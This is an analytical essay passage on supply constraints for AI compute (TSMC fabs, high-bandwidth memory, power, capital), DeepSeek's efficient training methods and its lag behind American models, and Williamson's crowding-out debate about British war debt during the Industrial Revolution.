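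| Response of supply | ε | More chips | Higher price | Time for one former year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 100% | 17.8 months |
| After a few months | 0.2 | 12% | 78% | 16.5 months |
| After two years | 2 | 59% | 26% | 13.5 months |
| Unlimited | ∞ | 100% | 0% | 12 months |

The last column covers the case where spending doubles every year and better chips and algorithms add the same growth as in the earlier examples.

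The formula applies only to spending that suppliers had not expected. Chipmakers also expand every year based on their own forecasts, with or without this unexpected spending. Not every seller raises its price when demand exceeds supply.

### Advanced chips

Nvidia, Google and others design AI chips, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. It prints circuits on silicon wafers in factories called fabs, then joins the finished processors to memory chips, a step known as advanced packaging. Capacity for either step can run short.

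In January 2026, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told analysts that large cloud companies had described TSMC's silicon as the bottleneck and advised him to ignore everything else (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). By July, he was saying that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He even welcomed a rival packaging technology because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. Most sellers emphasize strong demand, but his claim is fairly believable because few also recommend a competitor.

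TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, joked in July that he would like to charge four or five times as much, but said his customers could not survive such an increase. TSMC therefore handles much of the shortage by making customers wait rather than by raising prices, so anyone who looked only at its prices would underestimate the shortage.

TSMC can raise output a little without new buildings. It is converting equipment from an older generation of chips to a newer one and getting more wafers out of each fab. Larger increases require new fabs. In April Wei said that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach mass production, Focus Taiwan reported. Developing a new generation of chips, building the capacity and bringing it to full output takes five to seven years.

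TSMC will open three more fabs for 3-nanometre chips, one of its most advanced kinds, in 2027 and 2028, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*. In October it brought the Arizona fab forward to the third quarter of 2027 and announced another in Taiwan for early 2028, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of its autumn earnings call. At the time, TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way and expected its revenue to grow by about 44% in 2026. That growth would be fast for a manufacturer of its size, but its largest end customers roughly doubled their capital expenditure in the same year.

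### Memory

An AI chip spends much of its time fetching data, so it needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In March 2026 the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group said the industry's supply of memory wafers was more than 20% below demand and that securing more would take at least four to five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*. Knight reports in *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027* that SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, predicted in July that 2027 would be the industry's worst year ever for supply.

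SK Hynix repeated in October that the memory shortage could last through 2030. Long-term agreements already covered more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The company benefits when customers believe this, because they sign contracts sooner and at higher prices, but its accounts also support the claim. In the third quarter it made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won ($78 billion), a margin of about 80%, which manufacturers rarely reach unless buyers have no alternative.

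Memory makers, unlike TSMC, have rationed supply mostly by letting prices rise. In February, Gartner forecast that the combined price of working memory and solid-state storage would rise by 130% by the end of 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. Gartner expected personal computers to cost 17% more, and shipments to fall by about 10% for personal computers and 8% for smartphones.

Memory makers can shift some of the capacity that would have served those missing computers and phones to high-bandwidth memory for AI. If AI uses a quarter of all memory capacity and higher prices lead everyone else to buy 10% less, that frees 7.5% of the total, enough to give AI 30% more without any new plants. The supply available to AI can therefore respond to price much faster than total supply does. But such shifts become harder to repeat as AI's share grows and fewer other buyers are left to outbid.

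New plants will come slowly. Samsung expects to open its next one by 2028, and Micron expects the first output from its new Hiroshima plant that year. SK Hynix aims to finish a packaging and testing plant at the end of 2027. If the executives are right about 2030, these plants won't close the gap.

### Electricity

In 2024, many people expected electricity to run short before chips did. That year, Epoch AI studied whether companies could keep quadrupling the computation used to train their largest models every year until 2030. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would likely be feasible, and that electricity would probably be the first limit, followed by chips.

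Epoch AI's estimate of the power needed started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 chips. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, they needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 training run would be 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need roughly 200 times as much power as Llama did, or about 6 gigawatts.

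So far the forecast looks wrong about which shortage would come first. The cloud companies that Wei questioned had started working on their power supply five or six years earlier, and they ran short of silicon first. The forecast was better on the details. It named packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the two constraints on chip production, and both were short in 2026. It also expected single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and Meta's planned Hyperion site, at two gigawatts, falls within that range. Its central estimate of the chips available for training by 2030 was the equivalent of 100 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip at the time. The range around that estimate, 20 million to 400 million, is so wide that the actual number will probably fall within it.

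Power could still become the constraint. Wei was repeating what cloud companies had told him, and those customers wanted him to build more fabs. If they arranged power five or six years before January 2026, they did so before ChatGPT existed and can hardly have planned for the demand of 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI thought developers could arrange large amounts of new gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to, and noted that the latest American power stations above 3 gigawatts had taken about five years to build. Developers who rely on the grid may also have to wait for new lines and substations.

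High electricity prices alone would not stop many data centres. The 200-megawatt campus described earlier has $5.6 billion of computing equipment. If that equipment loses a fifth of its value every year, a year spent waiting for power costs the owner about $1.1 billion. Running at full power for a year would take about 1.75 million megawatt-hours, so the owner could pay an extra 64 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times what American factories pay, and be no worse off than if it had waited. Owners are therefore willing to pay for generators on site or for a direct connection to a power station. Amazon signed a contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its data centre in Pennsylvania, but two utilities challenged it because they thought Amazon would avoid its share of the grid's costs.

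Governments can also delay a project that already has funding and chips. Texas paused data-centre approvals in August 2026. A developer can't shorten the pause by offering more for electricity, although it may be able to restart the approval process in another state.

Cahn's *AI in 2026*, a December 2025 forecast from the venture capital firm Sequoia, suggested that one sign of data centres becoming the bottleneck would be hyperscalers putting new chips in warehouses because they had nowhere to install them. Wei said in July that TSMC was checking the progress of its customers' buildings to make sure this didn't happen. By October investors were worried about delays in data-centre construction, which Ganglani gives as one reason AI shares had fallen. Those delays might come from a lack of power, but a shortage of cooling units or electricians could equally cause them.

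### Whether bigger projects slow growth

In 2025 Epoch AI made a more general argument that growth in compute would soon slow down. It starts from the lead time, the time between deciding on a project and using the result. As a laboratory's investment grows, it has to wait for things that take longer to make:

| Investment in compute | What the laboratory waits for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
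| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a fab | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced fab | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI concluded from these estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times moved the date to about 2035.

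A longer lead time does not slow growth by itself. A shipyard that takes three years to build a ship can still launch one every month if it starts one every month. The argument also depends on investors waiting to see what one project earns before they pay for a larger one. Epoch AI expected them to wait, because a mistaken thousandfold expansion would cost far more than a mistaken tenfold one.

In 2025 and 2026 the largest builders raised their capital expenditure faster each year, and they were planning another large increase for 2027 before most of the 2026 data centres had earned anything. Memory buyers were already signing contracts for 2028. Some builders also cut lead times. Musk's company xAI finished its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days, while similar projects usually took one to two years.

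The lead times have proved more accurate. TSMC's figures for new fabs are close to those in the table, and Meta will start renting Hyperion only in 2029, about four years after it announced the project. Investors also became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. So the slowdown that Epoch AI described may have started later than it expected. Its size was always uncertain. According to the same essay, a tenfold increase might add only four months, in which case the trillion-dollar date would move much less.

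### Why the factories were not there

If a fab takes three to five years to reach mass production, extra capacity for 2026 had to be started between 2021 and 2023. TSMC invested $167 billion in the five years to 2025, including $101 billion in the last three. It spent an average of about $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022, then roughly $30 billion a year in 2023 and 2024, the two years after ChatGPT's release. Spending rose to $41 billion in 2025, and the plan for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion. Between 2022 and the autumn of 2025, TSMC's revenue grew by 50% and its capital expenditure by 10%. The technology analyst Ben Thompson calls this restraint the "TSMC Brake", a phrase that Cahn repeats.

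Memory makers had even more reason to be careful. Prices had collapsed shortly before the AI boom, and in early 2023 Micron was cutting 15% of its staff, Knight recalls. Companies are unlikely to order new factories soon after layoffs, even if chatbots look promising.

TSMC had the money to build more fabs. It generated more cash than it invested in 2025 and held about $110 billion in cash and securities by mid-2026. But it lacked confidence that customers would still want the chips when the fabs opened. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about investing more than $50 billion in a year, and that a careless decision would be a disaster for TSMC. In July he told analysts that he also doubts the total his customers ask for, since each of them plans to win the same market.

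An example shows how much this confidence matters. A plant might cost $20 billion and earn, in today's money, $30 billion if AI demand holds up and $5 billion if it collapses. The maker will build only if it thinks the chance of good demand is above 60%, the point at which it breaks even on average. If customers promise to pay at least $10 billion whatever happens, the break-even point falls to 50%. One use of the memory industry's long-term agreements is to move part of the risk in this way to the companies that want the chips most.

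Such a promise depends on the customer's ability to keep it, so a shortage of finance can worsen the shortage of materials. When lenders lose confidence in an AI company, its suppliers have reason to lose confidence too, and they may delay plants that would have opened in 2029 or 2030. There were small signs of this in October. SK Hynix's shares had lost half their value since the middle of the year, and the company postponed a stock-market listing for Solidigm, its American unit, because of market conditions. It planned to invest at least 40 trillion won in capacity in 2026, a third more than the year before. It could have afforded to build more, since it also planned to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, much of it from the one-off sale of an investment.

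Conversely, when memory becomes more expensive, the same data centre needs a larger loan. If memory makes up a fifth of its cost and the price of memory doubles, the project costs 20% more and computes no faster. Some of the rise in capital expenditure in 2026 must therefore have gone on higher prices. This may be why Broadcom's chief executive could call capital the biggest constraint of the years ahead in the same month that SK Hynix forecast a memory shortage until 2030.

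The opposing view is that a plant takes years to build however much anyone pays. SemiWiki quotes Wei as saying "no shortcuts" about Terafab, Musk's plan to build his own chip factories. Musk has plenty of capital, but a newcomer also needs the know-how to run a fab, and customers who have spent two or three years designing chips for it. 张 reports that by October TSMC was in talks about Terafab and insisted on running any joint factory itself.

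Wei is right about the wait, at least for the next two or three years. But money affects how many fabs are under construction during that time. Starting four fabs instead of two doesn't open any of them sooner, but it doubles the new capacity when they open. More generous guarantees in 2023 would probably have made chips less scarce in 2026, while a guarantee signed now can do little before 2029.

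Until new plants open, operators can try to get more work out of the chips they have. St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues (2026), in *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, warn that companies "cannot simply buy their way to growth" when hardware is scarce. The four Microsoft researchers examined one busy hour of real requests to AI models in one region and found that long requests were holding up short ones that shared the same chips. When they sorted the requests into three groups by length and gave each group its own chips, they needed only about half as many chips. No fab could have doubled the supply of chips that quickly. However, one hour in one region is thin evidence for the whole industry, and the method helps with answering customers, not with training new models.

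## DeepSeek and progress with fewer chips

Unlike the American start-ups that struggled to raise money in the autumn of 2026, DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, had enough money, but US law kept it from buying the best chips. In December 2024 it still released DeepSeek-V3, a model trained with less than $6 million worth of computing time that did about as well as leading American models on many tests. If other companies could do the same, a shortage of chips or capital might hardly slow AI progress.

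### Short of chips, not money

*Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, recounts that in October 2022 the US government restricted exports of chipmaking equipment and of the most powerful chips for training language models. Nvidia then designed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, for Chinese customers. The US government banned it too a year later.

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which already owned about 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. In an interview published in Chinese in July 2024, he said he had no plans to look for investors in the short term. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said. "Bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." DeepSeek was short of chips only by the standards of its American rivals. Later that year, the chip analyst Dylan Patel guessed that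 it had access to more than 50,000 chips of the generation that includes the H100 and H800.

By 2026 Liang did want investors. In June DeepSeek raised over 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), about 20 billion of it from Liang himself, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation* (2026). Except for a state-backed fund, the outside investors got no voting rights and cannot sell for five years, so they have little power to demand early profits. In November DeepSeek raised another 100 billion yuan or so, implying a valuation of $86 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026).

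RB.RU's *Разработчик DeepSeek увеличил свою оценку до $50 млрд*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the June money was for research and more computing infrastructure. DeepSeek's newer models run on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and trend's *DeepSeek erhält 12 Mrd. Dollar für KI-Entwicklung* reports that DeepSeek is developing a programming environment for those chips. Running a finished model is easier than training one, so this doesn't show that Huawei has replaced Nvidia in DeepSeek's research. But Huawei's chips may help explain why Liang began to raise money. Extra cash is of little use to a company that can't legally buy the chips it wants until a domestic supplier sells acceptable ones.

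### How V3 saved computation

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an ordinary model uses every parameter for every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, plus one that handles every token. For each token, the layer scores how well each expert suits it, sends it to the eight highest-scoring experts, and adds up their results, weighted by score.

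By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If all 671 billion parameters had taken part, it would have needed 18 times as many. The real saving is smaller, because a model that uses all its parameters usually performs better than one of the same size that uses only a few of them.

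Splitting the model into experts creates two problems. The first is that if most tokens go to a few experts, the chips holding the others sit idle. DeepSeek therefore added a bonus to each expert's score when choosing the eight, and lowered the bonus if the expert had received too many tokens or raised it if the expert had received too few. The second problem is that tokens have to travel between chips, which at first took about as long as the calculations. The links between machines carried only 50 gigabytes a second, compared with 160 within a machine. DeepSeek limited each token to four machines and wrote software that moves one batch of data while the chips work on another.

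The second method saves memory. To produce the next token (a word or part of a word), a model uses a "key" and a "value" for each earlier token. The key determines how relevant the token is, and the value holds the information to pass on. The model stores them so that it doesn't have to recalculate them, but in a long conversation they fill the chip's memory. V3 instead multiplies each token's internal representation by a matrix that turns it into a much shorter list of numbers. It stores that list, along with a small key for the token's position, and uses other matrices to rebuild the full keys and values when it needs them.

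This reduces the stored data by up to 93.3%, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), so the same memory can hold up to 15 times as much text. It lowers the cost of answering users more than the cost of training.

DeepSeek's third saving was to do most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits can cover only a narrow range. If all the numbers in a large table share one scale, a single value of 1,000 can cause a value of 0.001 to be rounded to zero. DeepSeek divided the tables into small groups, each with its own scale, so that an extreme value affects only the numbers in its group. It also found that the H800 lost accuracy when adding up long lists of products, with errors of up to nearly 2% in one test, so it moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after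 every 128 products. It kept 16 or 32 bits for the most sensitive calculations. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training.

### What $5.6 million paid for

Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. The main stage took 2.664 million GPU-hours and ran on 2,048 H800 chips for 54 days. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives a training cost of $5.576 million.

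That figure covers only the final training run. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also omits salaries and, because it assumes rented chips, the cost of buying them. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, and the 50,000 in Patel's guess would cost $1.5 billion. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from another DeepSeek model, R1, whose training isn't included in the figure. A competitor with $5.6 million and no chips, staff or earlier models could not have produced V3.

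V3's efficiency was closer to the existing trend than its price suggested. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released 21 months before V3. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as in the earlier examples, a model as good as GPT-4 would have needed about a seventh as many operations by the time V3 came out. V3 used about a sixth, but it was also better than GPT-4, scoring 133 against 126 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. DeepSeek was therefore probably ahead of the trend, but not far ahead.

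### Newer models and how far they trail

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It is more than twice the size of V3 but uses only a third more parameters per token. It compresses the stored attention data along the length of the text, and one of its attention methods uses only the 1,024 most relevant entries. In September, DeepSeek compressed the data further in a smaller model to make long tasks cheaper to run, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

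V4-Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. Most of the strongest Chinese models are open, while the strongest American ones are closed and available only through their owners. Comparing open and closed models is therefore a rough way to compare companies with fewer chips to those with more, although some American companies also publish open models.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open model lagged closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the open model with the highest score on its index and found the last date on which no closed model had been clearly better. The average lag grew to six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one it was catching up with.

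The lag in everyday use may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers prepare more for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite its fame, but that newer Chinese models can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

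The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only skill at cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. One set of 70 short tasks tests separate skills, such as finding a weakness in a program. In a longer test, the model must break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI puts less weight on the longer tests because it has few of them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar comparison from October.

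| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Open and closed models on many tests, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Chinese and American models on many tests, since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for V4-Pro |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2, more for V4-Pro |
| Cyber skills, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |

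V4-Pro was far cheaper to use than the models it trailed. At advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. But a company can set low prices to win customers, so the difference in computing costs may be smaller.

### Ingenuity or imitation

One interpretation is that scarcity made Chinese companies more efficient and so delayed them by only months. DeepSeek clearly did some of its work in response to its hardware. It restricted where tokens travel, which it would have had less reason to do if its chips had faster connections. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a laboratory with small training runs can also take more risks, because a failed run wastes less money.

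But Liang did not think scarcity had put China ahead. In the 2024 interview he estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training methods, and another factor of two to data. He also said V3's compressed attention began with a young researcher who wanted to design an alternative to the standard method, and that a team then spent months making it work. Curiosity and patience seem to have mattered at least as much as the export controls.

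DeepSeek also needed compute to test its ideas. Before it relied on 8-bit numbers for V3, it trained two trial models on about a trillion tokens each. Epoch AI notes that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed modern language models and the first reasoning models.

The other interpretation is that followers need less compute because leaders have already shown what works, so followers can skip many of the approaches that don't. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months. One was DeepSeek's R1, and Epoch AI guesses that training it took about a tenth of the compute used to train o1.

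Followers can also train their models on the answers that leading models give, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI thinks distillation could reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

A lag of a few months is also less impressive than it sounds when AI is advancing quickly. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, uses equally good methods and grows at the same rate. With effective compute growing 14.7-fold a year, as in the first example, the follower is

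ln 10 / ln 14.7 ≈ 0.86 years

behind, or about ten months. If spending grows by 70% a year instead of 3.5-fold, the lag is 14 months. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, so better methods, copying and preparation for tests would together have to make up for only a factor of two to three.

The tenfold gap is realistic for some companies. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI also guesses, with low confidence, that the overall gap between American and Chinese companies has stayed about the same. Chinese companies therefore had less compute than their rivals, but their compute kept growing. Their record is evidence about the effect of starting with less compute, but it is little evidence about what happens when compute stops growing.

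It is even weaker evidence about a shortage that affects the leaders. Suppose a follower always reaches each level of capability six months after the leader, whose capability doubles every four months. After two years, the follower reaches about 23 times the leader's starting level. If a capital shortage lengthens the leader's doubling time to seven and a half months, the follower reaches only about five times that level. The lag is six months in both cases, so measuring it would not reveal the slowdown.

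If scarcity mattered more than imitation, companies with few chips should sometimes reach a new level of capability first. But American companies have developed every leading model on Epoch AI's index since 2023. This suggests that imitation matters more, although a follower could be very inventive and still not overcome a tenfold disadvantage.

If followers depend on copying, their lag should grow when leaders keep their strongest models to themselves. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, rivalled leading American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But it was far behind them when British and American government institutes tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may be the reason. Leading companies try to stop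 their models from helping with attacks, so those skills should be harder to copy. But a model prepared mainly for public benchmarks could show the same pattern.

The clearest evidence would come from a period when all the leading companies' compute stopped growing at once, because if only one ran short, it could copy the others. A company could also run a smaller test. It would give two equally able teams the same research problem but different amounts of compute, with no access to outside models or unpublished results, and compare how quickly each finds a more efficient method.

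## War borrowing and Britain's Industrial Revolution

A shortage that affects every leading company at once is rare, but British industry may have suffered one between the 1760s and the 1820s. Britain had spinning machines and better steam engines, yet its economy grew slowly. The economic historian Jeffrey Williamson blamed the government's heavy borrowing to fight France. If he was right, a shortage of capital held back the most important new technology of the age for decades.

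### New machines and slow growth

British output per head grew by 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, according to Broadberry, in *British Economic Growth and Development*. That was well above the 0.13% a year of the previous six centuries, but slow by later standards. Ventura and Voth, in *Debt into Growth*, reproduce Knick Harley's estimates for the economy as a whole:

| Growth per year | 1760–1800 | 1801–1831 | 1831–1860 |
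|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.0% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Capital | 1.0% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Labour | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

Until the 1830s, capital grew only slightly faster than the workforce. In *Credit rationing and crowding out during the industrial revolution*, Temin and Voth (2005) remark that British workers in 1830 had about as many tools, buildings and desks as their great-grandfathers had.

Investment was low too. Ventura and Voth think it rose from around 8% of GDP to over 12% after 1760. VoxEU's more recent *Capital and economic growth in Britain, 1270–1870* puts domestic investment at barely 10% of GDP even in the 1860s. The full study of the same name, Broadberry and de Pleijt (2021), attributes more of the growth in output per worker to productivity than to extra capital. That could mean that capital mattered little, or that there was too little of it to make much difference.

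Part of the explanation is that the new industries started small. Cotton production rose 42-fold between 1780 and 1860, but cotton and the other modernising industries made up only 13% of industrial output in 1770 and 36% in 1831. Even very fast growth in such a small part of the economy adds little to total output. Williamson wanted to know why the new industries did not make up a larger share of the economy sooner.

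### A pound for the navy, a pound less for industry

Between 1692 and 1815 Britain was at war for nearly two years in every three, and its government debt rose from 5% of GDP to over 200%. In *Why Was British Growth So Slow During the Industrial Revolution?* (1984), Williamson argued that this borrowing explained why investment was low. Savers who bought government bonds had less to put into factories and houses, an effect economists call crowding out. He assumed that each pound lent to the state displaced a pound of private investment. Temin and Voth report that, on this assumption, real income would have grown about 1.5 percentage points a year faster without the French wars, roughly twice as fast as it did.

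The same assumption can give a smaller loss. In *Debt, Deficits, and Crowding Out*, the economic historian Gregory Clark calculates that one-for-one crowding out would have left output up to 20% lower in the 1820s, when the debt was largest relative to GDP. Output was then growing by about 2% a year, so Britain would have been about nine to twelve years behind where it could have been. Williamson's extra 1.5 points a year over the 22 years of the French wars would have raised output by nearly 40%.

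Both figures assume that government borrowing reduced private investment one for one. The economist Robert Barro has argued that taxpayers foresee the taxes that will repay a government's debt and save more to meet them, so private investment need not fall. Clark doubts that people at the time could have worked out how much to save. Britain held its first census only in 1801, and a 420-page history of the national debt published in 1810 never compared the debt with national income. Foreign lending could have offset little of any fall in investment, because foreigners held only about 2% of the long-term debt by 1815.

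### What interest rates show

If war borrowing had made savings scarce, private borrowers should have paid higher interest rates. Heim and Mirowski (1987), in *Interest Rates and Crowding-Out During Britain's Industrial Revolution*, found that the limited evidence on interest rates did not support Williamson. Rates were somewhat higher during the wars with revolutionary France, but inflation-adjusted rates were lower. Williamson replied that lenders expected prices to fall after the war, so the real return they expected was high.

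Heim and Mirowski also objected to using the growth of the recorded debt to measure how much the government took from savers. In wartime the government often sold bonds at a discount. If it sold a £100 bond for £60, the debt grew by £100, but savers had paid only £60.

Clark looked for signs of scarce capital in other markets. He collected thousands of details about land, houses and loans from official reports on English charities, covering 1725 to 1839. Neither the government's deficits nor its total debt had any visible effect on returns on land or houses. House rents rose slightly less than building costs between 1780 and 1815, although a shortage of money for housebuilding should have made rents rise faster. Brick output showed no clear link to government borrowing either.

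Houses and other structures made up most of the capital stock, so these results are strong evidence against one-for-one crowding out. However, the government borrowed 15% of GDP in 1796, and Clark could not say with confidence where the money came from.

### Why a ceiling hides scarcity

Temin and Voth think interest rates don't show whether war borrowing left less credit for private borrowers. Parliament capped the interest on private loans at 6% until 1714 and 5% after that, but exempted government bonds. A lender who ran short of money could not legally charge more than the cap, so he had to turn borrowers away.

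Suppose that at 5% interest private borrowers want £100 million and savers supply £100 million. For every extra percentage point, borrowers want £10 million less and savers supply £5 million more. The government then borrows £20 million for a war:

| | Interest rate on private loans | Private lending | Fall in private lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 5% | £100 million | |
| War, no ceiling | 6.3% | £87 million | £13 million |
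| War, ceiling of 5% | 5% | £80 million | £20 million |

Without a ceiling on interest rates, people save more because the rate is higher, and their extra saving replaces a third of what the government borrows. Under a ceiling, they have no such incentive, so private lending falls by the full £20 million. The recorded rate is still 5%, even though some of the borrowers whom lenders refuse would pay 7%. Williamson used this effect of the ceiling to defend his one-for-one assumption.

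Lenders might have rationed credit even without the law. Adam Smith defended the ceiling in 1776 because he thought that at 8% or 10% most loans would go to "prodigals and projectors", meaning spendthrifts and promoters of risky schemes. Clark adds that the ceiling was easier to avoid than Williamson supposed. A saver who wanted more than 5% could buy a house and let it instead of lending someone else the money to buy it. Mortgage lending would then fall without reducing the number of houses.

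### One bank's books

Temin and Voth could not use interest rates to judge how scarce credit was, so they measured the amount of lending. Because national figures don't exist, they used the balance sheets of Hoare's Bank, a private bank in London's West End, from 1702 to 1862. In the early eighteenth century, 92% of the bank's interest-bearing loans were at the legal maximum rate. In a separate study, *Private borrowing during the financial revolution*, they found that the 1714 cut in that maximum sharply reduced the number of customers the bank could serve at a profit.

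Hoare's paid no interest on deposits, so when the government issued bonds, customers withdrew their money to buy them, and the bank had to keep more cash ready. In 1759, during the Seven Years' War, it told a customer, "At present we do not advance Money to anyone on any security." Its typical loan lasted only 281 days, so it could shrink its lending quickly.

Temin and Voth compared the bank's lending in each year with a fitted long-run trend. Lending was 8.1% below trend in the median war year and 5.6% above it in the median peace year. They also found that a rise of about 8% in government debt reduced lending by 3% in the first year and by 5.5% in the third.

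This is good evidence that war borrowing made it harder to get a loan from Hoare's. The link to industry is weaker. The table shows how far industrial output was from its own trend:

| | Lending above trend | Lending below trend |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | +3.2% | +3.3% |
| War | +3.7% | −6.0% |

Temin and Voth point to the bottom row, where output fell only in wars with tight credit. But in peacetime, tight credit at Hoare's made no difference to output. The worst wars may have both tightened credit and damaged industry in other ways, such as by cutting off export markets. Hoare's also lent mostly to wealthy people, often against land or jewellery, so its customers were not representative of cotton manufacturers.

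Temin and Voth estimate crowding out at 0.20 to 0.34 and compare this with Williamson's figure of one. But their figure is the percentage by which lending falls when the debt rises by 1%, while Williamson's is the number of pounds displaced by each pound the government borrows. If the government owed £600 million and private loans totalled £200 million, a 1% rise in the debt would be £6 million and a 0.3% fall in lending would be £0.6 million, so each pound borrowed would displace £0.10 of loans. Because the actual total of private loans is unknown, we can't use their estimate to judge how close Williamson was.

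### How the mills grew without lenders

Another historian, M. M. Postan, had argued in 1935 that Britain's "reservoirs of savings were full enough", but that the channels from them to industry were "few and meagre". This was partly because the law limited English banks to six partners, which kept them small, and required a company to have a royal charter to sell shares to the public. Most wealth belonged to landowners, many of whom looked down on trade.

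Manufacturers managed largely without these savings because an early cotton mill needed little fixed capital (buildings and machines). An owner could convert an existing building, use a stream for power and add machines a few at a time. Much of his money was tied up in raw cotton and unsold yarn, and suppliers often let him pay later. Ventura and Voth note that one large warship cost more than all the capital in the most expensive ironworks of the day. Mirowski, however, has argued that the historical evidence for the usual view that mills were cheap is weak.

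Retained profit is usually the cheapest source of finance, and for these manufacturers it was often the only one. Ventura and Voth cite estimates that capital in manufacturing earned over 10% a year, rising to 25% later in the period. The 42-fold growth in cotton production averaged 4.8% a year. If capital grew at the same rate as output, an owner who earned 10% could keep up with the industry by reinvesting about half his profits. Retained profits were therefore enough for mills, but the railways of the 1840s had to raise money from the public.

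The high profits also show that the new industries were short of finance, even if the country as a whole had savings to spare. If outsiders had been free to invest in mills, they would have done so until the returns fell much closer to the 5% they could earn on a loan. But if landowners would never have invested in mills, the government's borrowing from them did not reduce the money available to mills.

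### Could the debt have helped?

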